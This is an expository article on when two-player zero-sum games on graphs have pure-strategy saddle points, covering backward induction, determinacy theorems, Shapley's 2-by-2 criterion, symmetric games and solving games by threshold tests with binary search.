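# Pure-strategy equilibria in two-player zero-sum games on graphs, and computing a minimax value without randomisation

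## Zero-sum games on graphs, strategies and saddle points

In a zero-sum game on a graph, two players move along the edges of a directed graph, and whatever one gains the other loses. In chess, for example, the positions are the vertices, the legal moves are the edges, and a win for White is a loss for Black. Computer scientists also use the model to study programs. One player stands for a program, the other for everything outside the program that could make it fail, and a strategy with which the first player always wins amounts to a correct program. According to the textbook *Games on Graphs* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), the field began in automata theory and logic, and researchers in program verification took it up later.

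Solving such a game means finding the payoff that each player can secure whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, players can't secure much without choosing at random, because any fixed plan loses to an opponent who guesses it. In chess, each side has a best plan that involves no chance. Such a plan is often just a list of moves that a computer can find by comparing outcomes, whereas finding a best plan that involves chance means calculating a set of probabilities.

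### Positions, plays and payoffs

*Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023, first online version) starts from a zero-sum game in which two players take turns, the result of every move is certain, and both players see everything that happens, including each other's moves. This last property is called perfect information.

A game graph is a finite directed graph whose vertices are positions and whose edges are legal moves. Every position belongs either to Max, who wants the payoff high, or to Min, who wants it low. A token starts at some position, and at each turn the player who owns its current position moves it along an outgoing edge. The path that the token traces, finite or infinite, is called a play.

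Many games have terminal positions, where play stops and Min pays Max. Bertrand and colleagues instead give every position an outgoing edge, so that play can always continue. A terminal position becomes one whose only edge leads back to itself, and going round that loop for ever is equivalent to stopping.

The payoff is a number assigned to each play. In chess it depends only on how the game ends. In other games it depends on the whole path, for example on the average of the numbers on its edges. Max receives the payoff and Min receives its negative, so the two amounts add up to zero. A win-or-lose game has only two possible payoffs, one if Max wins and one if Max loses.

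In a small example graph, Max controls position a and can move the token to position b or to a terminal position with payoff 2. Min controls b and can move the token back to a or to a terminal position with payoff 5. A play that alternates between a and b forever has payoff 0.

### Pure, positional and randomised strategies

A pure strategy is a rule that determines every move of one player without randomisation. The rule may depend on the whole play so far, so it is formally a function from finite plays to edges. For example, a pure strategy for Max on the small graph is "go to b on the first visit to a, and take the 2 if the token comes back". It gives Min one chance to make a mistake that lets Max win 5, at no loss to Max.

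A positional strategy is a pure strategy in which each move depends only on the current position. Max has two here, "at a, always take the 2" and "at a, always go to b". The cautious rule in the previous paragraph is not positional, because it prescribes different moves at a on different visits.

A randomised strategy can choose moves with probabilities. For example, Max could toss a fair coin at every visit to a, take the 2 on heads and go to b on tails. If Min always sends the token back, heads eventually comes up with probability 1 and Max collects 2. With randomised strategies, the payoff means the expected payoff, which is the average payoff over all plays, weighted by their probabilities.

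Max has infinitely many pure strategies even on this tiny graph, because the token can return to position a any number of times, each time with a new history on which Max's choice can depend. Positional strategies are always finite in number, so knowing that a best strategy is positional makes the search for one finite. The search can still be long. A player who owns ten positions with two moves each has 1,024 positional strategies, and a player who owns a hundred such positions has about 10^30.

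### Maximin, minimax and value

Given a starting position, a pure strategy σ for Max and a pure strategy τ for Min, the token traces exactly one play, which has payoff f(σ, τ).

Every σ carries a guarantee, the lowest payoff to which any τ can push it. The maximin is the highest guarantee available to Max. Every τ likewise sets a ceiling, the highest payoff that any σ can reach against it, and the minimax is the lowest ceiling available to Min. In symbols, with "sup" and "inf" for the least upper and greatest lower bound:

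maximin = sup over σ of inf over τ of f(σ, τ)

minimax = inf over τ of sup over σ of f(σ, τ)

The maximin is the payoff Max can guarantee when announcing a strategy first, and the minimax is the payoff Min can limit Max to when Min announces first. If the two are equal, that number is the value of the game from that starting position.

A saddle point is a pair (σ\*, τ\*) from which neither player gains by deviating alone. That is, f(σ, τ\*) ≤ f(σ\*, τ\*) ≤ f(σ\*, τ) for every σ and τ. The name suits a table of payoffs, where a saddle point is an entry that is lowest in its row and highest in its column. With the token starting at a, the positional strategies of the small graph give this table:

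| | Min goes back to a | Min goes to the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Max takes the 2** | 2 | 2 |
| **Max goes to b** | 0 | 5 |

The row minima are 2 and 0, so Max can guarantee 2. The column maxima are 2 and 5, so Min can hold Max to 2. The top left entry is therefore a saddle point. It remains a saddle point when the players may also use history-dependent strategies, because Max cannot get more than 2 against a Min who always goes back, and Min never gets to move if Max takes the 2 at once.

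The maximin is at most the minimax in every game. For every pair σ, τ, the guarantee of σ is at most f(σ, τ), which is at most the ceiling of τ. Since every guarantee is at most every ceiling, the highest guarantee is at most the lowest ceiling.

All saddle points of a zero-sum game also have the same value. If (σ\*, τ\*) and (σ′, τ′) are both saddle points, then f(σ\*, τ\*) ≤ f(σ\*, τ′) ≤ f(σ′, τ′). The first inequality holds because Min cannot gain by leaving τ\*, and the second because Max cannot gain by leaving σ′. Swapping the two pairs gives the opposite inequality, so the payoffs are equal.

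The second proof depends on the players' interests being opposed. Two drivers choosing a side of the road don't have opposed interests. They are in equilibrium when both keep left or both keep right, and they may well prefer one to the other. In a zero-sum game, all saddle points have the same value, so the players don't have to choose among them, and finding one is enough to find the value.

A game can have a value but no saddle point. Suppose Max owns a position with a loop and an exit. Leaving after n rounds of the loop gives a payoff of 1 − 1/(n + 1), and never leaving gives 0. Max can get as close to 1 as desired, so the value is 1, but no strategy attains it. For such cases, Bertrand and colleagues define ε-optimal strategies, which guarantee a payoff within ε of the value.

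### Matching pennies and von Neumann's theorem

The gap between maximin and minimax can be as large as the payoffs allow. In matching pennies, each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and both reveal their coins together. Max wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

| | Min: heads | Min: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Max: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Max: tails** | −1 | +1 |

Each row has a minimum of −1, so the pure maximin is −1. Each column has a maximum of +1, so the pure minimax is +1. No entry is both the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Whichever sides of their coins the players show, the loser would have done better by showing the other side.

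Now suppose Max plays heads with probability p. The expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if Min plays heads, and 1 − 2p if Min plays tails. *Zero-Sum Games*, an online textbook chapter, treats Max's choice as a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Max wants the largest u with 2p − 1 ≥ u and 1 − 2p ≥ u. Adding the two constraints gives 0 ≥ 2u, so u cannot exceed 0, and u = 0 requires p = 1/2. By symmetry, Min also does best by playing each side with probability 1/2, so the value of the game is 0.

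That 0 is an average, and each round still has a payoff of +1 or −1. Max loses the guarantee if Min learns the result of Max's coin toss before choosing.

The best probabilities in ordinary rock-paper-scissors are equal because the game is so symmetrical. The same chapter changes the game so that the row player wins or loses 2 instead of 1 when playing Paper. The row player's best mixture is then 2/5 Rock, 1/5 Paper and 2/5 Scissors, while the column player's is 1/3 of each. The value is still 0. The row player's probabilities are hard to guess from the rules, and calculating them takes several rounds of algebra even for this three-by-three table.

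John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomisation always closes the gap when the table is finite. Let M be a matrix of payoffs, and let x and y be the probabilities with which Max picks a row and Min picks a column, so that the expected payoff is xMyᵀ. Then

max over x of min over y of xMyᵀ = min over y of max over x of xMyᵀ.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite matrix game has a value v, and both players have strategies that secure it. These strategies may have to be mixed, as in matching pennies. The table for the small graph has a pure saddle point, so one player can secure v by always choosing the same row and the other by always choosing the same column. Neither player can improve on a pure saddle point by randomising, because an expected payoff is an average of pure payoffs, and an average of numbers that are all at most v is also at most v.

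Finiteness also matters, because a game with infinitely many pure strategies may have no value even with randomisation. Suppose Max and Min each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever mixture Max adopts, Min can name a number that Max almost never exceeds, and Max can do the same to any mixture of Min's, so the game has no value. A graph with a cycle can also give a player infinitely many pure strategies. Such a game cannot be written as a finite matrix unless one first shows that a finite set of strategies, such as the positional ones, is enough.

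### The same game with visible moves

Suppose now that Min sees Max's coin before answering, and the payoffs are unchanged. The game graph has a first position that belongs to Max, two positions that belong to Min (one after heads, one after tails), and four terminal positions. Max still has two pure strategies, but Min now has four, because each of Min's strategies must specify an answer to heads and an answer to tails.

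| | Always heads | Always tails | Copy Max | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Max: heads** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Max: tails** | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Min wins against either coin by playing "do the opposite", so each entry in that strategy's column is a saddle point and the value is −1. If Min has to go first instead, Max copies the coin and the value is +1. In both orders, the second mover wins with a positional strategy.

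Those two values, −1 and +1, are the pure maximin and pure minimax of the original table. When Max moves first and Min sees the move, Max gets the most that an announced choice can guarantee. Simultaneous play doesn't specify who announces first, and the gap between the two values is the advantage of going second. Taking turns with visible moves removes the gap because the rules determine which player sees the other's move before choosing.

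A win-or-lose game is called determined if there is no gap between its maximin and minimax values over pure strategies, which means that one of the players has a pure strategy that always wins. The players cannot both have such a strategy, because both would then win when the two strategies were played against each other. But it is possible that neither player has one, as in simultaneous matching pennies.

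Visible matching pennies lasts only two moves, so we can solve it by working back from the end (backward induction). A play on a graph with cycles may never end, in which case there is no last move to work back from. We therefore need to identify which features of a game make randomisation unnecessary.

### Measuring the cost of a solution

Bertrand and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "solving" a game: deciding whether Max can guarantee a given number, computing the value, and constructing an optimal strategy. The complexity of each task is the number of computing steps it takes as a function of the input size, which is the number of bits needed to write down the graph and the payoffs.

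An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Linear programming has had such algorithms for decades, so the value of a finite matrix game can be computed in polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older ellipsoid method needs more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the input have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many numbers there are. OpenAI found one for linear programming in November 2026, settling a long-standing question. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, also lists a new polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, moves are visible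 and chance may also move the token.

An algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time if its running time is polynomial in the values of the input numbers, rather than in the number of their digits. A payoff of one billion can be written in 30 bits, but an algorithm that counts up to it takes a billion steps. Such an algorithm is practical only when the payoffs are small.

Quasi-polynomial time is n raised to a power of log n, which is between polynomial and exponential. For n = 1,024, n³ is about a billion, n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, and 2^n is about 10^308.

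NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all groups of 300, but checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a proof. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether every question in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

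## Testing whether a pure saddle point must exist

If the players move one at a time and see every move, and the game graph has no cycles, a pure saddle point must exist whatever the payoffs are. If the players move this way but play can go on forever, the answer depends on how the rules define the payoff, and known theorems cover nearly every definition in use. If the players move at the same time or hide their moves, one usually has to write the game as a table and compare its entries to find out whether a pure saddle point exists.

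### Visible moves and no cycles

In a graph without cycles, every play ends at a terminal position. One can also list the positions so that every move leads to a position later in the list. Backward induction works through the list from the end and gives each position p a number v(p):

- If p is terminal, v(p) is its payoff.
- If Max moves at p, v(p) is the highest number among the positions that Max can move to.
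- If Min moves at p, v(p) is the lowest number among the positions that Min can move to.

For example, suppose Max starts at a and can move to b or c, which both belong to Min. From b, Min can end the game with payoff 3 or 7. From c, Min can end it with payoff 4 or move to d, where Max can end it with payoff 1 or 6. Max would take the 6, so v(d) = 6. Min prefers 3 to 7 at b and 4 to 6 at c, so v(b) = 3 and v(c) = 4. Therefore v(a) = 4. Max should move to c, and Min should then take the 4.

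The number at the starting position, v(start), is the value of the game. To prove this, let σ\* be the positional strategy in which Max always moves from a position p to one with the same number, v(p). Such a move exists because v(p) is the highest number one move away. When Max follows σ\*, the number stays the same at Max's moves, and it cannot fall at Min's moves because v(p) is then the lowest number Min can reach. The final payoff is therefore at least v(start), whatever Min does. By the same argument, the corresponding strategy τ\* for Min keeps the payoff to at most v(start), whatever Max does. Hence (σ\*, τ\*) is a saddle point, even against opponents who remember the whole play or randomise their moves.

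Backward induction takes little computation because it works through the positions without listing the plays. Suppose a graph has 30 layers of two positions each, followed by two terminal positions. Max and Min own alternate layers, and each position has a move to both positions in the next layer. More than a billion plays (2^30) start from each position in the first layer, but backward induction processes only 120 edges.

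The proof fails if players cannot see the current position. In matching pennies with hidden coins, Min wants to answer heads with tails and tails with heads. But Min cannot tell the two positions apart, so it must make the same move at both and cannot pick the lower number at each. Chance moves don't cause this problem, because a position with a chance move gets the average of the numbers that follow it.

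### Who proved it

Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess contains what is generally regarded as the first theorem of game theory. Zermelo asked what it means for White to have a winning position, and how many moves White then needs. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found no backward induction in it, though many textbooks credit him with the method. He assumed finitely many positions but no stopping rules, so a game could go on forever, with no last move to work back from.

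Zermelo claimed that White never needs more moves to win than there are positions. He argued that if a winning line went through the same position twice, White could play on the first visit as on the second and leave out the moves in between. Dénes Kőnig pointed out in 1927 that this assumes Black will also reply in the same way. László Kalmár fixed the proof a year or so later. He described White's winning positions as the smallest set that contains every position from which White can move into the set and every position from which Black cannot avoid moving into it. The set of positions from which White can win without repetition also has both properties, so it includes all the winning positions.

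Kalmár also clearly stated what people now call Zermelo's theorem. From any position, either one player can force a win or both can avoid losing, and in each case a strategy that depends only on the current position is enough.

Schwalbe and Walker think that the first proof by backward induction appears in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They found that Harold Kuhn, in 1953, was the first to mention Zermelo in connection with induction. Other writers credit Kuhn with the method itself. For example, Boros and Rand (2009), in *Terminal games with 3 terminals have proper Nash equilibria in pure positional strategies*, attribute it to his papers of 1950 and 1953. Kuhn's version covers any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed, and gives each player a pure strategy from which they gain nothing by deviating alone.

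### Endless play

Backward induction has nowhere to start if play can go round a cycle forever. In 1953 David Gale and F. M. Stewart proved a theorem that covers many such games. It applies to win-or-lose games with visible moves in which one player's winning set, the set of plays that this player wins, is open. The set is open if every play in it has a finite beginning that guarantees the win however play continues. For example, if Max wins by reaching a red position, Max's winning set is open because nothing that happens afterwards can undo the win.

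Gale and Stewart showed that every such game is determined. Suppose Max's winning set is open, and call a finite play "good" if Max has a pure strategy that wins from there on. If the game is good at the start, Max can force a win. Otherwise Min can keep it from ever becoming good:

- When Max is to move, no move can make the play good, because Max could then have won by making that move.
- When Min is to move, at least one move leaves the play not good. If every move made it good, Max could wait for Min's move and then use the winning strategy that goes with it.

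Min always chooses such a move. If Max won the resulting infinite play, some finite prefix of it would already have settled the win, and that prefix would be good. No prefix of this play is good, so Min wins.

In chess without stopping rules, any win for White takes finitely many moves, so by the theorem either White can force a win or Black can avoid losing. The same holds with the colours exchanged. If neither player can force a win, both can avoid losing, which gives the three cases of Zermelo's theorem.

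Other winning conditions are not settled at any finite stage. Suppose Max wins by visiting red positions infinitely often. After any finite number of moves, the red visits may continue or stop, so neither player's winning set needs to be open. But the condition is a combination of open ones, since it requires at least one red visit, at least two, and so on. Borel sets are the sets one can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that every win-or-lose game with visible moves and a Borel winning set is determined.

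Martin's later version of the proof replaces the original game with a larger one, in which the players announce extra information about their plans along with their moves. With the right announcements, a finite part of the play settles who wins, so Gale and Stewart's theorem applies. A winning strategy for the larger game then translates into one for the original. Buffard, Levrel and Mayo (2024), in *Borel Determinacy*, present a streamlined proof that also uses ideas of Moschovakis and Hurkens. Manthe (2025), in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*, wrote Martin's proof in Lean 4, so a computer has checked every step. The theorem is therefore safe to rely on, but it doesn't provide a practical algorithm, because the larger game can have infinitely many possible moves even if the original graph has only a few positions.

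A Borel condition is usually easy to recognise. Any condition is Borel if it consists of a statement about the first n moves with phrases such as "for every whole number" and "for some whole number" in front of it. For example, "the average payoff per move is at least t in the long run" means that for every k there is some N such that, for every n above N, the average over the first n moves is greater than t − 1/k. Nearly all the conditions people use in games on graphs have this form.

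A similar theorem holds for games with more than two payoffs. *Blackwell Games*, a paper on infinite games with simultaneous moves, points out that a game with visible moves has a value if its payoff function is bounded and Borel. Such a game also has a pure saddle point if only finitely many payoffs are possible, but it may not if there are infinitely many, as in the earlier game where Max gets closer to 1 by staying longer in a loop.

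### Undetermined games on a finite graph

A finite graph doesn't by itself guarantee that a game is determined. Suppose Max owns two positions labelled 0 and 1, Min owns two more with the same labels, and every position has a move to both of the opponent's positions. A play is an endless sequence of zeros and ones that the players choose in turn. There are as many such sequences as there are real numbers, and the graph doesn't restrict which of them can count as wins for Max.

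The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that for some winning sets neither player has a winning strategy. With the axiom, we can arrange all the pure strategies of both players in an infinitely long list so that each has fewer predecessors than there are real numbers. We then go through the list and, for each strategy, choose a play that could occur when its player follows it and that we have not yet awarded to either player. We award that play to the opponent. Such a play always exists, because the opponent's free choices lead to as many different plays as there are real numbers, and the earlier steps have used fewer. Every strategy therefore loses at least one play, so neither player has one that always wins.

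This construction gives no rule for telling who has won a given play, so such a game is unlikely to come up in practice. The standard axioms, known as ZFC, also don't settle whether all games with analytic winning sets are determined (*Independence Phenomena in Mathematics*, 2024). Analytic sets are more complex than Borel sets. A typical analytic condition says that some endless sequence fits the play in a certain way.

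These theorems guarantee pure strategies, but those strategies may depend on the history of the play. Whether a positional strategy is enough depends on the payoff.

### Games given as a table

If the players choose simultaneously, or the game is already written as a table, the test is whether the highest row minimum equals the lowest column maximum. A finite table has a pure saddle point exactly when these two numbers are equal. Suppose both are v. The entry where the row with the highest minimum crosses the column with the lowest maximum is at least v, because v is the lowest number in the row, and at most v, because v is the highest in the column. The entry is therefore v and is a saddle point. Conversely, if there is a saddle point, Max can guarantee its payoff and Min can hold Max to it, so the two numbers are equal.

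*Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints* (2020), a blog post, has this example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −0.850 | 1.529 | 0.896 | −0.850 |
| **Row 2** | −1.878 | 1.233 | −0.200 | −1.878 |
| **Row 3** | 0.546 | 0.762 | 1.763 | 0.546 |
| **Row 4** | −0.449 | 3.136 | 1.345 | −0.449 |
| **Column maximum** | 0.546 | 3.136 | 1.763 | |

The highest row minimum and the lowest column maximum are both 0.546, so Max should choose the third row and Min the first column. The test reads every entry once for the rows and once for the columns.

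Most tables of this size have no saddle point. Goldman found in 1957 that if the entries of an m by n table are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution, the probability of a saddle point is

m! n! / (m + n − 1)!

An entry shares its row and column with m + n − 2 others. It is a saddle point if it is larger than the m − 1 others in its column and smaller than the n − 1 others in its row. Of the (m + n − 1)! equally likely orders of the entry and these others, (m − 1)!(n − 1)! satisfy this condition. Ties have probability zero, so at most one of the table's mn entries can be a saddle point. We can therefore multiply the probability for one entry by mn to get the formula.

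| Size of table | Probability of a saddle point |
|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 by 3 | 0.3 |
| 5 by 5 | about 0.04 |
| 10 by 10 | about 0.0001 |

The formula doesn't apply to tables that come from games with visible moves, because the same outcome appears in several cells. Visible matching pennies gives a 2 by 4 table. A random table of that size has a saddle point with probability 0.4, but this one has a saddle point for any payoffs assigned to its four outcomes. Game theorists call a table of outcomes with this property "tight".

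### Shapley's theorem on 2 by 2 tables

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1964 that a table has a saddle point if every 2 by 2 table inside it has one. Each 2 by 2 table consists of the four entries where two rows cross two columns.

A short proof works if all the entries are different. It appears in *Saddle Point* (2021), a solution to an exercise from a game theory course. Let A be the highest row minimum. If A is not a saddle point, its column contains a larger entry, so let B be the column's maximum. Let C be the minimum of B's row. C is less than A, because A is the highest of the row minima. Let D be the entry in A's row and C's column. D is greater than A, because A is the minimum of its row. These four entries form a 2 by 2 table:

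| | A's column | C's column |
|---|---|---|
| **A's row** | A | D |
| **B's row** | B | C |

The row minima are A and C, while the column maxima are B and D, so this small table has no saddle point. Every table without a saddle point therefore contains a 2 by 2 table without one.

This proof can fail when there are ties. For example, if A, C and D are all equal, D is a saddle point of the small table. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* handles ties by using v, the table's value when players may randomise. The proof starts with a column that has as few entries above v as possible. Suppose it has k ≥ 1 such entries, one of them in row r. Row r must also contain an entry of at most v, since otherwise Max could guarantee more than v by always choosing r. The column containing that entry also has at least k entries above v, all outside row r, whereas the first column has only k − 1 outside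 row r. So in some other row the second column is above v and the first is not. These two rows and two columns form a table with entries above v on one diagonal and at most v on the other. It has no saddle point, which contradicts the assumption. Hence some column has no entry above v. By the same argument some row has no entry below v, and the two cross at a saddle point.

Shapley's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If matching pennies had a third option for Max that always paid 2, the table would have a saddle point, but the original four entries still wouldn't. The condition is also very strong. Shapley showed that any table that satisfies it has a row whose best entry is no better for Max than the worst entry of another row, or a column with the corresponding property for Min. One can delete that row or column and repeat until a single row or column is left.

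For a particular table, Shapley's test is slower than comparing minima and maxima. A 10 by 10 table has 100 entries but 2,025 subtables of size 2 by 2. The theorem is more useful for proving that a whole family of games has saddle points. For example, if each payoff is the sum of a number for the row and a number for the column, every 2 by 2 subtable has a saddle point, so the whole table does too.

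Shapley also proved a version for larger tables inside the given one, but it requires that no two entries in the same row or column are equal. This example shows why:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Row 3** | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Deleting any one column leaves a table with a saddle point, but the full table has none, because its highest row minimum is −1 and its lowest column maximum is 0. The two zeros in the second column make this possible.

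### Symmetric games

Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric because both players have the same options and swapping their choices negates the payoff. In symbols, f(x, y) = −f(y, x), so every entry on the main diagonal is 0. Matching pennies is not symmetric in this sense, since its diagonal entries are +1.

*Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) shows that a symmetric game of this kind has a pure saddle point exactly when it is not a generalised rock-paper-scissors game. A symmetric game is a generalised rock-paper-scissors game if every column of its payoff matrix contains a positive number, which means that every option loses to some other option.

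To see why, suppose (x, y) is a saddle point. By symmetry, (y, x) is one too. In a zero-sum game, combining Max's strategy from one saddle point with Min's from another gives a saddle point, so (y, y) is also one. Its payoff of 0 is the highest in column y, so that column has no positive entry. Conversely, if column y has no positive entry, then by symmetry row y has no negative entry, so the 0 where they cross is a saddle point.

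Duersch and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors plus a fourth option, B, that beats the other three:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Column B has no positive entry, so both players should choose B.

One can sometimes confirm that a saddle point exists without looking for such a column. Duersch and colleagues proved that a finite symmetric game has a pure saddle point if its options can be ordered so that every column is single-peaked, meaning that its entries never rise after they have fallen. Columns are often single-peaked when the options are quantities such as prices, where the payoff rises up to some best price and then falls. The theorem does not hold without symmetry. Matching pennies has no pure saddle point, even though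 each of its columns is single-peaked because it has only two entries.

The condition is not necessary either. In the table with option B, the lowest entry is in the Scissors row in the first column, the Rock row in the second and the Paper row in the third. In a single-peaked column, a unique lowest entry must be in the first or last row. Rock, Paper and Scissors cannot all be first or last, so no order of the rows makes every column single-peaked.

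*A sufficient condition on the existence of pure equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) gives a weaker sufficient condition, called sign-quasiconcavity. This condition covers single-peaked games and games with a generalised ordinal potential, a function that increases whenever a player gains by changing strategy alone. *Existence of pure equilibria in symmetric two-player zero-sum games* (Ismail and Peeters, 2025) continues this work on potential and single-peaked games. The column test gives an exact answer for a finite table that is already written out, so conditions like these matter mainly when one knows the general shape of the payoffs but doesn't have a table.

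Duersch and colleagues also extend their test to asymmetric games. The players play the game twice, swapping roles for the second round, and neither sees the other's choices in either round. The combined game is symmetric, and it has a pure saddle point exactly when the original has one. But each option in the combined game is a pair of original options, so a 10 by 10 table becomes a 100 by 100 table. Comparing row minima and column maxima in the original table is much quicker.

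### Why tables don't work for large graphs

One could in principle also test a game on a graph by writing out its table, but a player with n positions and two moves at each has 2^n positional strategies. In the graph with 30 layers, Max and Min own 30 positions each, so each has about 1.07 billion positional strategies and the table has about 1.15 × 10^18 entries. A computer reading a billion entries per second would need more than 36 years to read it once, whereas backward induction solves the game by looking at 120 edges.

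On a graph with cycles, a table of positional strategies can also give the wrong answer. Suppose Max moves at position c and can go to d or e, each of which leads straight back to c. Max wins by visiting both d and e infinitely often. Max's two positional strategies are "always go to d" and "always go to e", and both lose. The table therefore has a saddle point at which Max loses, although Max can win by alternating between d and e.

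## Reducing many payoffs to win or lose by thresholds

One can solve a game with many payoffs by asking, for each possible payoff t, whether Max can guarantee at least t. Each question is a win-or-lose game, called the threshold game at t. It has the same graph and moves as the original, but Max wins exactly when the original payoff is at least t. In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) use the term "threshold problem" for the question of whether a player can guarantee a given payoff.

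If the original game has finitely many payoffs, we can find its value from who wins each of its threshold games, and their winning strategies are optimal in the original game. Any algorithm for win-or-lose games can therefore solve games with finitely many payoffs.

### The threshold theorem

A game with finitely many payoffs has a pure saddle point exactly when all its threshold games are determined.

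Suppose they are all determined. Max wins the threshold game at the lowest payoff with any strategy, because every play pays at least that much. Let v be the highest payoff at which Max wins, and let σ\* be a strategy that wins there. If v is the highest payoff of all, σ\* always earns exactly v and forms a saddle point with any strategy of Min's. Otherwise, let w be the next payoff above v. Max cannot win the threshold game at w, so Min has a strategy τ\* that does. Then:

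- If Max follows σ\*, the payoff is at least v.
- If Min follows τ\*, the payoff is less than w. It is therefore at most v, because no payoff lies between v and w.

When Max plays σ\* and Min plays τ\*, the payoff is exactly v. Max cannot raise the payoff above v against τ\*, and Min cannot lower it below v against σ\*, so the pair is a saddle point.

Conversely, suppose (σ\*, τ\*) is a saddle point with payoff v. Max wins the threshold game at t with σ\* if t is at most v, and Min wins it with τ\* if t is above v, so every threshold game is determined.

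Only the payoffs themselves need testing as thresholds. If the payoffs are 0, 2 and 5, thresholds 3 and 5 give the same win-or-lose game. These are the payoffs in the small graph where Max can take 2 or pass the token to Min, who can send it back or end the game with payoff 5. Endless play gives 0. Max wins at threshold 2 by taking 2, and Min wins at threshold 5 by always sending the token back, so the value is 2.

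Le Roux (2012), in *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium*, proves the step from determined games to a saddle point and calls it "minimax transfer". The proof does not use the graph, so it also works for games given as tables. The saddle point consists of two strategies that win threshold games, so it is positional if those strategies are. Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, prove a version of the equivalence for strategies with limited memory. A saddle point in strategies with m bits of memory exists exactly when, in every threshold game, one of the players has a winning strategy with m bits of memory.

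### What the threshold games look like

The threshold game often has a simpler description than the original. Suppose every edge carries a number and the payoff is the highest number that occurs infinitely often. Then Max wins at threshold t exactly when numbers of at least t occur infinitely often. The table lists this payoff with three others.

| Payoff of a play | Max wins at threshold t if |
|---|---|
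| The number at the terminal position where the play ends | the play ends at a position that pays at least t |
| The highest number that occurs infinitely often | numbers of at least t occur infinitely often |
| The lowest number that occurs infinitely often | numbers below t occur only finitely often |
| The long-run average of the numbers | the average is at least t in the long run |

The first row also requires a payoff for endless play, which is compared with t. Automata theorists call the winning conditions in the second and third rows Büchi and coBüchi conditions. *History Determinism vs. Good for Gameness in Quantitative Automata* (2021) uses this correspondence to show that thresholds on such payoffs define Borel sets and notes that thresholds on long-run averages do too. By Martin's theorem, all four kinds of threshold game are determined.

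### Finding the value by binary search

Suppose the game has k payoffs. Testing them one by one from the bottom can take k − 1 calls to a win-or-lose solver. Binary search is faster, and starts with a threshold in the middle of the list. If Max wins, the value is at least that threshold, and if Min wins, it is lower. Either way, about half of the payoffs remain, and the search repeats on those.

After about log₂ k calls (rounded up), only one payoff, v, is left. A thousand payoffs take 10 calls and a billion take 30. If the solver also returns winning strategies, the search needs no further calls to find a saddle point, because it has already tested v and the next payoff above it. If v is the lowest or highest payoff, one of these tests is unnecessary and one player can use any strategy.

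For example, consider this table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

It has seven different payoffs, from 0 to 6, so three calls are enough:

1. At threshold 3, Min wins with column 2, whose entries are 2, 0 and 2. The value is therefore 0, 1 or 2.
2. At threshold 1, Max wins with row 1, so the value is 1 or 2.
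3. At threshold 2, Max wins with row 1 again, because its entries are 4, 2 and 5. The value is 2.

Row 1 and column 2 form a saddle point. Row 3 and column 2 also give a payoff of 2 but are not a saddle point, because Min could switch to column 3 and lower the payoff to 1. So an entry can equal the value without its row and column both being best strategies.

For a table this small, comparing row minima with column maxima is quicker. Thresholds are more useful when the game is on a graph and its table would be too large to write out, since the solver can work on the graph itself. If the game ends on reaching a position with a payoff, for instance, each call to the solver only has to compute an attractor, the set of positions from which a player can force the play into a given target set. Programs for chess and similar games use the same kind of yes-or-no test, called a null-window search.

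### Threshold games that neither player wins

Matching pennies has two payoffs, −1 and +1. Max wins at threshold −1 with either coin. At threshold +1, Max needs the coins to match:

| | Min: heads | Min: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Max: heads** | Max wins | Min wins |
| **Max: tails** | Min wins | Max wins |

No row is all wins for Max and no column is all wins for Min, so neither player has a winning pure strategy. The threshold game is therefore not determined, and by the theorem, matching pennies has no pure saddle point.

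More generally, Max wins at every threshold up to the pure maximin, and Min wins at every threshold above the pure minimax. Neither player wins at thresholds above the maximin and no higher than the minimax. If such thresholds exist, binary search will test at least one of them. If every threshold it tested had a winner, it would end with two neighbouring payoffs, the lower won by Max and the higher by Min, so the maximin and minimax would be equal.

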